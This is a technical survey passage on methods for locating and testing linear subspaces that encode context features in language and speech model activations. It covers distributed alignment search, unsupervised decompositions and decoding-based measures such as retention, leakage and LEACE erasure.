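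In a preliminary sweep, Juan and colleagues found that k = 32 was the most accurate size. They then chose k = 22, the smallest tested size that kept at least 90% of that accuracy in all four conditions (addition and subtraction, each as text and as an image). The resulting subspaces produced the complete predicted answer in 69.3–86.2% of swaps. A stricter threshold would have given a larger k, so 22 is a practical compromise, not the number of dimensions the model uses for numbers.

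Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and chose the size that best balanced changing the intended fact against leaving others alone. For most facts, that was 512 or 2,048. Some of these facts have many possible values, such as 158 countries, but others have few, such as six continents, so the number of possible values alone doesn't seem to determine the best size.

### Training the boundary

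A sweep requires a separate training run for every value of k. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns k together with the rotation. It replaces the choice between swapping a coordinate and leaving it alone with a mask that can take any value between 0 and 1. For rotated coordinate i, the mask is

mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a and b are the start and end of the block of coordinates for the variable, and β is a temperature. With ∘ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the rotated activation after the swap is

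(1 − m) ∘ Rh_base + m ∘ Rh_source.

During training, β falls from 50 to 0.10. Suppose a = 0 and b = 100. At β = 50, the mask is 0.53 for coordinate 50 and 0.26 for coordinate 150, so the swap mixes base and source in both. At β = 0.10, the mask is 1 for coordinate 50 and 0 for coordinate 150. Wu and colleagues rounded the mask to exactly 0 or 1 before testing.

A high temperature lets hundreds of coordinates influence where the boundary moves. At β = 0.10, only coordinates within a fraction of a step of the boundary noticeably affect it, so it barely moves. Lowering the temperature too fast could fix k before the rotation has sorted the useful directions to one side. Wu and colleagues gave the boundaries a learning rate ten times that of the rotation to help them move in time.

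They tested the method on Alpaca with prompts that ask it to say yes only if a price lies between two limits. Alpaca answers 85% of these correctly. The table shows the best swap accuracy over all layers and tokens for four hypotheses about how Alpaca does the task, along with the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Variables in the hypothesis | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
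| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both limits together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two hypotheses clearly fit better. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars still reached an accuracy of 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, so it had not just memorised particular prices.

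In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the activation's dimensions, or about 200 to 400, although the answer to a yes-or-no question could fit in one. The loss does not penalize size, so training can keep dimensions that are unnecessary but harmless. The learned k is therefore best read as a sufficient number of dimensions, and a sweep over smaller values can test how many are necessary.

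### A search that found its variable

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, give one of the clearest examples of a sweep over k that identifies a meaningful value. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of facts such as "pf = p", in which letters stand for elements of a mathematical group, a set with a multiplication rule whose products stay within the set. The letters change meaning from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer the rule from the facts in each sequence.

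In one example sequence, the facts pf = p, ee = n, ae = f, pp = e and pn = f are followed by the question pe = ?. The letters that occur in facts with p or e are a, e, f, n and p, and the answer has to be one of them. Todd and colleagues call this set the closure. In a group, multiplying p by two different elements never gives the same result, so the facts that start with p rule out p, e and f. Similarly, the facts with e in second place rule out n and f, which leaves only a.

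They hypothesized that the model represents the closure and the eliminated letters separately, then subtracts one set from the other. To find a subspace for the closure, they paired sequences that differed in both sets. They predicted that, after a swap, the model would answer with the letter left over when the closure came from one sequence and the eliminated letters from the other. Copying the whole activation would give the wrong answer, so these pairs can detect a subspace that is too large.

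They tried ten values of k from 2 to 32 at different locations in the network. In the output of the final attention layer, about 16 dimensions were enough for an accuracy of at least 99%. At the input to that layer, the best subspaces reached only about 70%, even with more dimensions, and at most other locations the swaps had little effect. The model's vocabulary also has 16 letters, so the subspace may have one dimension per letter, representing whether that letter belongs to the closure. Linear classifiers trained inside the subspace identified whether individual letters belonged to the closure with 91–96% accuracy, which supports this interpretation.

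Training used 2,000 pairs, far fewer than the 16,128 free parameters of a 16-dimensional subspace of the model's 1,024-dimensional activations. Accuracy on held-out pairs was still high, which shows that a search can succeed with more parameters than examples if the pairs share a real structure.

The search for the eliminated letters failed at first. With the same k and similar pairs, accuracy stuck at about 75% even with more training. Nearly all the failures (99.9%) involved the identity element, which leaves any element it multiplies unchanged. Without these cases, accuracy quickly became almost perfect. Other experiments showed that the model uses a different mechanism for them, so accuracy had stalled because the hypothesis wrongly included them. Todd and colleagues could rule out a general problem with the optimiser because the same procedure had already found the closure in the same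 layer.

### A search that did not

The search for the carry in column addition, described earlier, is much harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examines two versions of Olmo-3-7B, one after the first stage of post-training and one after all stages. The two problems in each pair have different carries into the tens or hundreds column but the same carry out of it, so changing the incoming carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer.

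The study trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs at four layers and two positions, used 256 other pairs to choose among three random starts, and tested the selected subspace on 64 new pairs. The table gives the results.

| Measure | First stage | All stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the subspace | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer, new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits unchanged, new pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

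The success rates on new pairs correspond to one and eight answers out of 64. A subspace with 2,137 dimensions has about 4.2 million free parameters, or roughly 4,000 per training pair, so it could easily overfit. The swaps didn't transfer the carry, and in the first version they often damaged the other digits instead. A boundary near the middle of the activation is therefore not evidence that the carry occupies half of it.

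A failed search can't prove that a variable is absent. Wu and colleagues note that a linear subspace can miss a variable that the network represents in a highly nonlinear way, and that researchers can only test the hypotheses they think of. The optimisation can also fail. Comparing accuracy on the training pairs and on new pairs helps to narrow down the cause. If accuracy is high only on the training pairs, the search has overfitted. If it is low on both, the likely causes are a poor optimum, the wrong location or the wrong hypothesis.

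Two other results make it less likely that a better optimiser alone would have found the carry. Linear classifiers predicted the incoming carry with only 71–74% accuracy at the end of the prompt, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, they were at most slightly better than guessing. Copying the complete layer-27 activations of the eight tokens before the relevant column also never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs. Complete activations include every possible subspace, so a subspace at those tokens and that layer could succeed only if other parts of the copied activations had been cancelling its effect.

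But this test didn't use layer 7, the layer that the DAS search selected, so it doesn't settle what happens there. A useful control would be to search the same layer and position for something the model certainly uses, such as one of the digits to be added. If the same procedure found the digit but not the carry, an optimisation failure would be a less plausible explanation. The model might also get many sums right without computing a separate carry.

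## What can be found when no context vectors are given?

The search for the carry depended on someone suspecting that the model computes a carry. A researcher can also work in the opposite order, finding subspaces from H alone and then checking which context features they track. This can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, and the labels can't bias the choice of subspace because the method never uses them. However, a feature of interest may not get its own subspace. Researchers can also easily misinterpret a subspace, since people can find a plausible theme in almost any set of texts.

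Without context vectors, the objective needs another criterion. Variance is a poor choice because most of it can come from a nuisance, as in the two-neuron example. Researchers have instead looked for subspaces that are independent of one another, directions along which activations change slowly through a text, and regions of activation space with their own local directions.

### Independent blocks

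*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) starts from the observation that a variable has only one value at a time. The previous token can't be both "the" and "a", so a network can pack the possible previous tokens into a small subspace with little interference. The previous token and the topic occur together, so representing them in perpendicular subspaces helps keep them from interfering with each other.

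Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, trains an orthogonal matrix R to separate such variables. It rotates each activation to ĥ = Rh and divides the d coordinates into blocks. If ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of activation n, the objective is

minimise (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ minₘ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₘ⁽ˢ⁾‖ over R, subject to RᵀR = I,

where m runs over all activations other than n. The nearest neighbour can differ from block to block. A token at position 100 of a contract might be closest to another contract in one block and to position 100 of a recipe in another. If a single block mixed topic and position, a close neighbour would have to match in both, which is rarer, so the distance would usually be larger.

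For example, suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, a and b, each uniformly distributed over an interval of length 2, from −1 to 1. When N points are spread over an interval of length L, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about L/(2N). After a 45° rotation, the coordinates are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which cover intervals of length 2√2, so the average distance is 41% larger. The rotated coordinates also depend on each other, because when one is near its extreme, the other must be near zero.

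The connection between distance and dependence comes from entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The total correlation between blocks is

Σₛ H(block s) − H(whole activation),

where H here stands for entropy. It is zero if the blocks are independent. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropy of the blocks lowers their dependence. In the example, the block entropies add up to 1.39 before the rotation and 1.69 after it, while the whole has an entropy of 1.39 in both cases. Nearest-neighbour distances are a standard way to estimate entropy, but the estimate uses their logarithms and the objective doesn't, so this argument is only a heuristic. The method also needs activations that are not Gaussian. If they were Gaussian and already white, every rotation would produce independent blocks.

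Gradient descent can train R with one of the orthogonal parametrisations described earlier, but it can't choose the block sizes. Huang and Hahn begin with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimate the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much information one block gives about the other. They divide this estimate by the pair's total number of dimensions and merge the two blocks if the result is above a threshold. Training ends when no pair's result is above the threshold. Features that often occur together in the data, such as a city's country and continent, therefore tend to end up in one block, even if a method with labels could separate them.

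### What the blocks contain

Huang and Hahn first tried the method on small networks that compress known features. In one network, 40 features in two groups of 20 shared a 12-dimensional activation, and at most one feature per group was active at a time. The network placed the groups in perpendicular subspaces, and the method recovered both, with six dimensions each. With 160 or 400 features, the result was close to the true structure, but some subspaces still mixed groups because the training had stopped at a local optimum. Huang and Hahn picked networks in which the perpendicular structure was clear, so these tests favoured the method.

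In GPT-2 Small, they started with blocks of 32 dimensions. To interpret a block, they took the activation at one token, searched about 1.2 million other activations for those pointing in nearly the same direction within the block, and read the texts those came from. The table gives their interpretations of all 11 blocks after the fifth layer.

| Block sizes | What the matching texts have in common |
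|---|---|
| 128, 128, 96, 96, 64 | The current token or the last few tokens |
| 64 | Repetition of the current token, if it is a fairly rare one |
| 64 | The previous token |
| 32 | Position in the text |
| 32 | Topic |
| 32, 32 | Nothing clear |

For example, the topic block grouped passages about software licences and separated them from medical descriptions and advertisements. The block sizes are multiples of 32 by construction, so they don't show how many dimensions a feature needs. Song and Zhong estimated about 11 dimensions for position in GPT-2.

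To test the blocks causally, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier research had located in GPT-2. One is the starting year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model favours endings above 32. They replaced one block at a time with its value from a prompt containing 1701. Replacing one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid ending by 30 percentage points, while the largest effect among the other 12 blocks was 5.4 points.

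Huang and Hahn summarised such results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if a single block has all of it. Their method's average over the five tests, including versions adjusted for block size and variance, was 0.71. Random rotations scored 0.21 and principal components at most 0.38. For the best alternative, which scored 0.56, they clustered the directions from a sparse autoencoder into subspaces. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They chose the settings for their method using the same five tests, and the 24 combinations they tried ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, so its lead over the clusters is less certain than its lead over the other baselines.

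The method also found blocks related to whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a false statement about which Nobel Prize someone had won, such as that Max Planck won the literature prize, then had it complete the same sentence. It followed the false statement about 60% of the time. Replacing the name with an invented one throughout the prompt leaves the model with no memory to draw on. When the researchers copied one block of 256 dimensions from such a prompt, the model always followed the false statement. Replacing only the first mention of the name breaks the link to the false statement, and copying the same block from these prompts did not change how often the model answered from memory. A different block, of 64 dimensions, affected only answers from the prompt.

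The separation is impressive because the method used no information about this conflict. But the blocks may contain something that supports the two mechanisms, such as the name or the fact that it is repeated, rather than the knowledge itself. The search is also slow, taking about eight hours on an H100 GPU for one layer of Qwen.

### Directions that change slowly

The topic of a text usually lasts for many tokens, whereas the current token changes at every step. A researcher can therefore look for context features by finding directions along which activations change slowly. Let C̄ be the covariance between activations τ tokens apart, made symmetric and averaged over several values of τ. The slowest directions w maximise wᵀC̄w/wᵀΣw, so they are the top solutions of the generalised eigenproblem

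C̄w = λΣw.

This has the same form as linear discriminant analysis, with nearby tokens treated as members of the same class. Dividing by the variance wᵀΣw keeps the method from choosing directions just because they vary a lot.

A preliminary experiment applied this to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. A direction's timescale was the number of tokens until the coordinate's correlation with its earlier value fell below a threshold, after subtracting each document's average. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the total timescale above what is typical for random directions. The table compares random directions in their span with random directions in other subspaces, on held-out documents.

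| Subspace | Median timescale, in tokens | Share slower than 95% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 31 slow directions | 25 | 100% |
| Top 31 principal components | 1.5 | 50% |
| Top 128 principal components | 1 | 29% |
| Top 256 principal components | 1 | 15% |

All directions in the span are slow, but to different degrees. The slowest had a timescale of 492 tokens, while random mixtures of the 15 least slow directions had a median timescale of 14 tokens.

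#### Why deleting principal components works too

Deleting 256 slow directions removed nearly all the persistence from slow directions fitted to other documents. Deleting the top 256 principal components had the same effect, but deleting 256 random directions had almost none. The effect of the principal components is surprising at first, because individually they aren't slow, and the top 256 contain only 52% of the squared length of the 31 slow directions.

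A small example explains both facts. Let s be a signal that stays constant through a passage, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ change randomly at every token. All four are independent with a variance of 1. Suppose the principal components of the activations are

x₁ = 4(s + f₁ + f₂ + f₃), x₂ = 2(s + f₁ − f₂ − f₃), x₃ = s − f₁ + f₂ − f₃ and x₄ = ½(s − f₁ − f₂ + f₃).

Each component gets only a quarter of its variance from s, so none is very slow. But x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄ = 16s, which is perfectly slow. The fast signals cancel the correlations that s creates between components at the same token, but not those between components at different tokens. The combination relies on these remaining correlations.

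The slow direction is (1, 2, 4, 8), with only 6% of its squared length along the top two components. Yet deleting those two components removes half of the persistence, because s then accounts for at most half the variance of any combination of x₃ and x₄. x₃ and x₄ have large weights only because their values are small. The slow directions give the weights for reading the signal from the activation, so their squared length is a poor guide to where the network carries the signal. When s changes, the activation moves along (4, 2, 1, ½), which has 94% of its squared length in the top two components.

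#### What the slow directions track

The experiment then identified passages of at least eight tokens where a direction's coordinate stayed in its top 5%. Directions in the slow subspace typically had such passages in 126 of 500 documents, compared with 18 for the top 31 principal components. The passages mostly shared a register, a type of website, a format or traces of web scraping, such as privacy notices. These labels are rough and come from only ten directions per subspace. The method would probably also find variables such as running totals if they changed slowly enough, but web pages contain few of them.

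As a control, shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the 90th percentile of the fitted directions' timescales from 17 tokens to 1. The persistence therefore doesn't come only from which words a document contains. But shuffling also breaks up sentences and runs of related words, so it can't show whether the directions depend on the wider document.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) used a more informative control on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, which joined intact sentences from different documents. Signals along the directions of a sparse autoencoder still faded faster in this text than in real documents, so some of the persistence depends on context beyond the sentence.

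They also trained a sparse autoencoder that learns how long each feature lasts. Feature j has a state that follows

stateⱼ(t) = λⱼ · stateⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) · inputⱼ(t),

where λⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and training raises it if the old state helps to reconstruct later activations. Most features turned out to be fast. A linear classifier using the slowest ones predicted a text's subject nearly as well as one using features selected with subject labels. Slow features can therefore track subject matter as well as formatting. Earlier methods built in more of the answer. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves a set of features for slow information and trains them to be similar at adjacent tokens, while *Priors in Time* (2025) splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new.

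The choice of layer affects what this approach can find. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average dot product between activations a given number of tokens apart and found that it falls more slowly with distance in deeper layers. They also trained a transformer on artificial sequences generated by a tree of hidden variables, where variables higher in the tree govern longer stretches. In the transformer's fourth layer, the representations of three such variables accounted for 55–95% of the measured correlation, depending on the distance. At least in that case, slow directions correspond to the variables that generated the sequences.

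### Regions with their own subspaces

Both approaches so far look for subspaces that apply to every input. But the directions that matter in a text about films may be irrelevant in a legal text. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, allow for this with a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into K regions and gives each one a centre and a subspace of its own. An activation in region j has the form

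h = μⱼ + Wⱼz + ε,

where μⱼ is the centre, Wⱼ is a d × r matrix, z contains r independent Gaussian coordinates and ε is noise that is independent across neurons. Training maximises the probability of the observed activations. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an activation belongs to each region. As with U, only the span of Wⱼ is meaningful.

Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions and r = 10. A small global subspace generally cannot replace these mixtures, because even 1,000 regions have 10,000 local directions in total, more than either model has dimensions. One region in Llama covered film and television genres, and its directions separated themes such as fantasy and espionage. Another contained only uses of the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and government bodies.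 A broad concept can span several regions. For 61% of the regions they examined, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme.

To test whether these components help locate a known variable, they used a benchmark that scores swaps. Three of its variables are facts about a city, and the fourth is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They trained smaller mixtures on the benchmark's own prompts without labels, then used labels only to learn which centres and local coordinates to swap. The table gives the percentage accuracy at the best layer, with DAS for comparison.

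| Model and variable | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
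| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture does well on the facts about cities, but not because of its local subspaces. Swapping only the centres in Gemma gave almost the same scores, and a single global factor analyser matched the mixture. For answer position, however, swapping only the centres lowered Gemma's accuracy from 80% to 39%, and the global factor analyser reached about 35% in both models. A good global subspace for answer position does exist, since DAS reached 92% with one. The local structure therefore helped an unsupervised method find the variable, but this doesn't show that the network represents it locally.

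A mixture also describes only the kinds of activations in its training data. It assigns an unfamiliar activation to the best available region even if the fit is poor, so the activation's apparent context may be wrong.

### A null result in Llama 3 8B

A simpler idea is to find the subspace that the model needs for each text and see what the subspaces of related texts share. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) tried this and found no shared structure. It collected the vectors from all 32 layers and all tokens of a text into one matrix and took the top n singular directions. It then restricted what every layer adds to the residual stream to those directions, and looked for the n at which the text became as probable as in the unmodified model. A short text about the meaning of life required 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions.

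The overlap between the subspaces of two texts is tr(P₁P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the projections onto those subspaces. For random subspaces of n₁ and n₂ dimensions in a d-dimensional space, the expected overlap is n₁n₂/d. The overlaps among four texts, including a passage on relativity and a list of French translations, matched this prediction to within about 1%. In a sample of 1,291 texts generated by the model, even the least-used direction belonged to the subspaces of about half the texts. The author concluded that the model has no dimensions reserved for one domain.

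However, the design could easily have missed a small shared subspace. Suppose two texts each need 2,000 dimensions, of which 32 are the same and the rest are random. The expected overlap is 32 + 1,968²/4,064 = 985, compared with 977 if all 2,000 are random. The difference is 0.9%, about the size of the reported error, so the design would not have detected a subspace as small as GPT-2's topic block or Gemma's slow subspace.

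The texts were also very short. The one about the meaning of life has roughly 70 tokens, so its matrix has about 32 × 70 = 2,240 rows and can span at most that many dimensions. The figure of 1,886 may be due as much to this limit as to the number of dimensions the model needs. The required number of dimensions also reflects everything that affects the text's probability, including grammar and individual words as well as context.

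As tailcalled points out, combining all layers could hide directions whose meaning changes from layer to layer, and ordering directions by singular value favours large ones over those that matter for the output. The 1,291 texts were mostly mathematics problems, which made them a poor sample for finding differences between domains. A better test would analyse one layer at a time, subtract the average activation, and compare many long texts on the same topic with texts on different topics.

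## Does the subspace contain the context feature, and nothing else?

Every method described so far returns a subspace, even if the feature isn't in it. A researcher can check the result by decoding, which means training one classifier to predict the feature from the projected activations and another to predict it from what the projection leaves out. These checks test only whether the subspace tracks the feature, because finding out whether the network uses the subspace requires interventions.

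### Four measures

Naowarat and colleagues turn this idea into four measures. The measures use a subspace fitted to one feature and a second feature that the subspace should not contain.

| Measure | Definition | Best value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the feature inside the subspace | Accuracy on the whole activation | Accuracy of guessing |
| Leakage | Accuracy for the feature outside the subspace | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy on the whole activation |
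| Purity | Error rate for the second feature inside the subspace | Error rate of guessing | Error rate on the whole activation |
| Interference | Error rate for the second feature outside the subspace | Error rate on the whole activation | Error rate of guessing |

Guessing here means always choosing the most common class. The limits hold because a projection can't add information for a linear classifier to find. Measured scores can still be slightly better than the "best" value, because a classifier with fewer inputs overfits less.

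No single measure is enough. The whole activation has perfect retention, and an empty subspace has perfect purity.

The two-neuron network from earlier shows how the measures trade off. Its activations are h₁ = c + z and h₂ = z + e, and we can treat the nuisance z as the second feature. Both features are numbers, so we use R² instead of accuracy and 1 − R² instead of the error rate.

| Projection | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
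|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, onto the carrying direction (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Orthogonal, onto the reading direction (5, −4) | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| LEACE | 0.56 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Best value | 0.56 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

LEACE has the retention of the reading direction and the leakage of the carrying direction, because its oblique projection measures c along the reading direction and subtracts it along the carrying direction. This causes some interference, because subtracting along the first neuron also discards the information about z that this neuron adds to the second neuron's.

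### Gender and profession in BERT

The measures need three separate data sets, one to fit the subspace, one to train the classifiers and one to test them. Testing a classifier on its own training data would reward overfitting. Training it on the data used to fit the subspace would hide leakage, since LEACE guarantees zero covariance on exactly those data. Earlier work on erasure often used the same data for both.

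Naowarat and colleagues first applied the measures to short biographies labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into a single vector. They compared five ways of fitting a subspace with a baseline of as many random vectors as there are classes. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Gender: retention | Gender: leakage | Profession: retention | Profession: leakage | Profession: purity | Profession: interference |
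|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Class means | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Covariance of H with C | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
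| Best value | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

All five methods retain gender almost perfectly, but they find different directions. Gender can still be decoded with 98.7% accuracy after removing the direction from logistic regression, while removing the one from the covariance method brings accuracy close to guessing. Measuring only retention would not have distinguished these two directions, so either could have been mistaken for BERT's representation of gender.

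The scores also repeat the pattern of the two-neuron example. LEACE matches discriminant analysis on retention and purity, and it matches the covariance method on leakage and interference. LEACE projects onto the same subspace as the covariance method, so its better scores come from the oblique projection.

Purity and interference depend on which feature the subspace is meant to capture. The one-dimensional gender subspace contains almost no information about profession, and removing it with LEACE raises the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. The profession subspace, however, contains a lot of information about gender. A classifier predicts gender with 99.2% accuracy from the version based on class means. Part of this overlap is probably unavoidable, because gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, and no method can completely separate features that are correlated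 in the data.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

The second experiment tested whether HuBERT, a speech model, separates what someone says from who is speaking. The two features were the phone (one of 39 speech sounds) and the speaker. Naowarat and colleagues fitted the subspaces to five hours of speech from 40 people. They then trained and tested the classifiers on recordings of 40 other people, so the phones were the same but none of the speakers had been used to fit the subspaces.

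| Method | Phones: retention | Phones: leakage | Speakers: retention | Speakers: leakage | Speakers: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 |
| Logistic regression weights | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 |
| Class means | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 |
| Covariance of H with C | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 |
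| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 |
| Best value | 87.8 | 7.8 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 |

Phones fit well into a small subspace, although after LEACE they can still be decoded with 29.6% accuracy on new data, compared with 7.8% for guessing. Speakers fit poorly: the best speaker subspace retains under 49% of the speaker information, and speakers can still be decoded with 54.4% accuracy after it is removed. Interference is close to its best value for both features, so removing one does little harm to the other. LEACE showed the same contrast between phones and speakers in other layers, though early layers retained more speaker information and also leaked more.

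The speaker result could mean that the subspace overfitted to 40 particular voices. To test this, Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to the same data they used to train the classifiers, and all four scores came close to their best values. They then fitted it to 1,172 speakers who were not in the test, keeping different numbers of HuBERT's 768 dimensions.

| Speakers used to fit | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
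|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

Adding speakers helps, and adding dimensions helps further but makes the subspace less pure. With 500 dimensions, a classifier can identify the phone from the "speaker" subspace 69.8% of the time. The high retention at that size is weak evidence, and less informative than the low leakage, because a random subspace with two-thirds of the dimensions would presumably also retain a lot, and the only random baseline has 40 dimensions.

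The same problem probably affects any feature with an open-ended set of values, such as topic. The averages for ten topics span at most nine dimensions, and an eleventh topic may not differ from the others along those nine.

### Is there only one such subspace?

Several subspaces can retain a feature equally well if the activation contains it more than once. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a network stores a binary value y in two coordinates, h = (y, y). A classifier might use only the first. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), and a newly trained classifier can recover y from the second without any loss.

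Jiang found this kind of redundancy in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones. After he deleted one classifier's direction, a new classifier came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. He then kept deleting directions and retraining the classifier, as in iterative nullspace projection. For 12 of 15 combinations of task and architecture, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 deletions out of 128 directions before accuracy fell to chance.

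As with parts of speech in BERT, this procedure can delete many more directions than necessary, so the number deleted doesn't measure the size of the representation. In Jiang's example, deleting the single direction (1, 1)/√2 removes y completely.

With unlimited data, linear decoding and an orthogonal projection, zero leakage requires the subspace to contain the carrying directions K. Full retention in the least-squares sense requires it to contain the reading directions Σ⁻¹K, provided that Σ is invertible. Meeting both requirements takes up to 2m dimensions for m context numbers. In the two-neuron example, the carrying direction is (1, 0) and the reading direction is (5, −4). Together they span the whole activation space, so no smaller subspace contains all the information about c and leaves none outside.

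Exact redundancy also makes the reading directions ambiguous. The covariance matrix of (y, y) has no inverse, and any weighted sum of the two copies gives a nonzero multiple of y unless the weights add up to zero. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) describes a more favourable case, in which the labels of several tasks depend on Gaussian inputs only through one shared subspace, the span of U. For a task with coefficients β, the average of inputs times labels is ΛUβ, where Λ is the covariance of the inputs. If Λ has an inverse and the tasks differ enough, we can solve for the span of U, but not its individual columns.

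There is no such guarantee for trained networks, so Naowarat and colleagues recommend checking both retention and leakage before studying the shape of a subspace. For example, related professions may lie close together in a subspace with high retention and high leakage, but another subspace might retain professions just as well and arrange them differently.

### What should the scores be compared with?

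A random k-dimensional subspace captures on average k/d of a d-dimensional activation's squared length, but it can retain far more than that share of what a classifier can decode. The 39 random vectors in the HuBERT experiment span 5% of the dimensions, yet a classifier can identify the phone from them 57.9% of the time. To see why, suppose two equally common classes lie ten standard deviations apart, with the same noise in every direction. Keeping a random 5% of the dimensions typically reduces the distance to √0.05 × 10 = 2.2 standard deviations, which is still enough for 87% accuracy.

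In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, random vectors retained 84.1%, the same as the whole activation. High retention in that network is therefore not evidence for any particular subspace.

Shuffling the context vectors across inputs tests for overfitting. After shuffling, a regression on all d dimensions has an expected R² of d/(n − 1) on its training data, or 0.77 for 768 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. On new inputs, the R² should be about zero or negative. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests geographic knowledge, repeats the shuffle ten times and reports 1 − (error / average error after shuffling). A score of 0 means no improvement over shuffled targets, and 1 means no error.

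A full shuffle also destroys simpler cues that might explain the score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* controls for one such cue, position, in classifiers that predict success or failure from hidden states. Some positions succeed more often than others, so a classifier could do well by recognising the position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only within each position, which preserves those success rates. All 50 classifiers still beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

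#### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. It recommends running the same analysis on B networks with random weights. If b of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The paper compared trained BERT with 100 random copies. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable.

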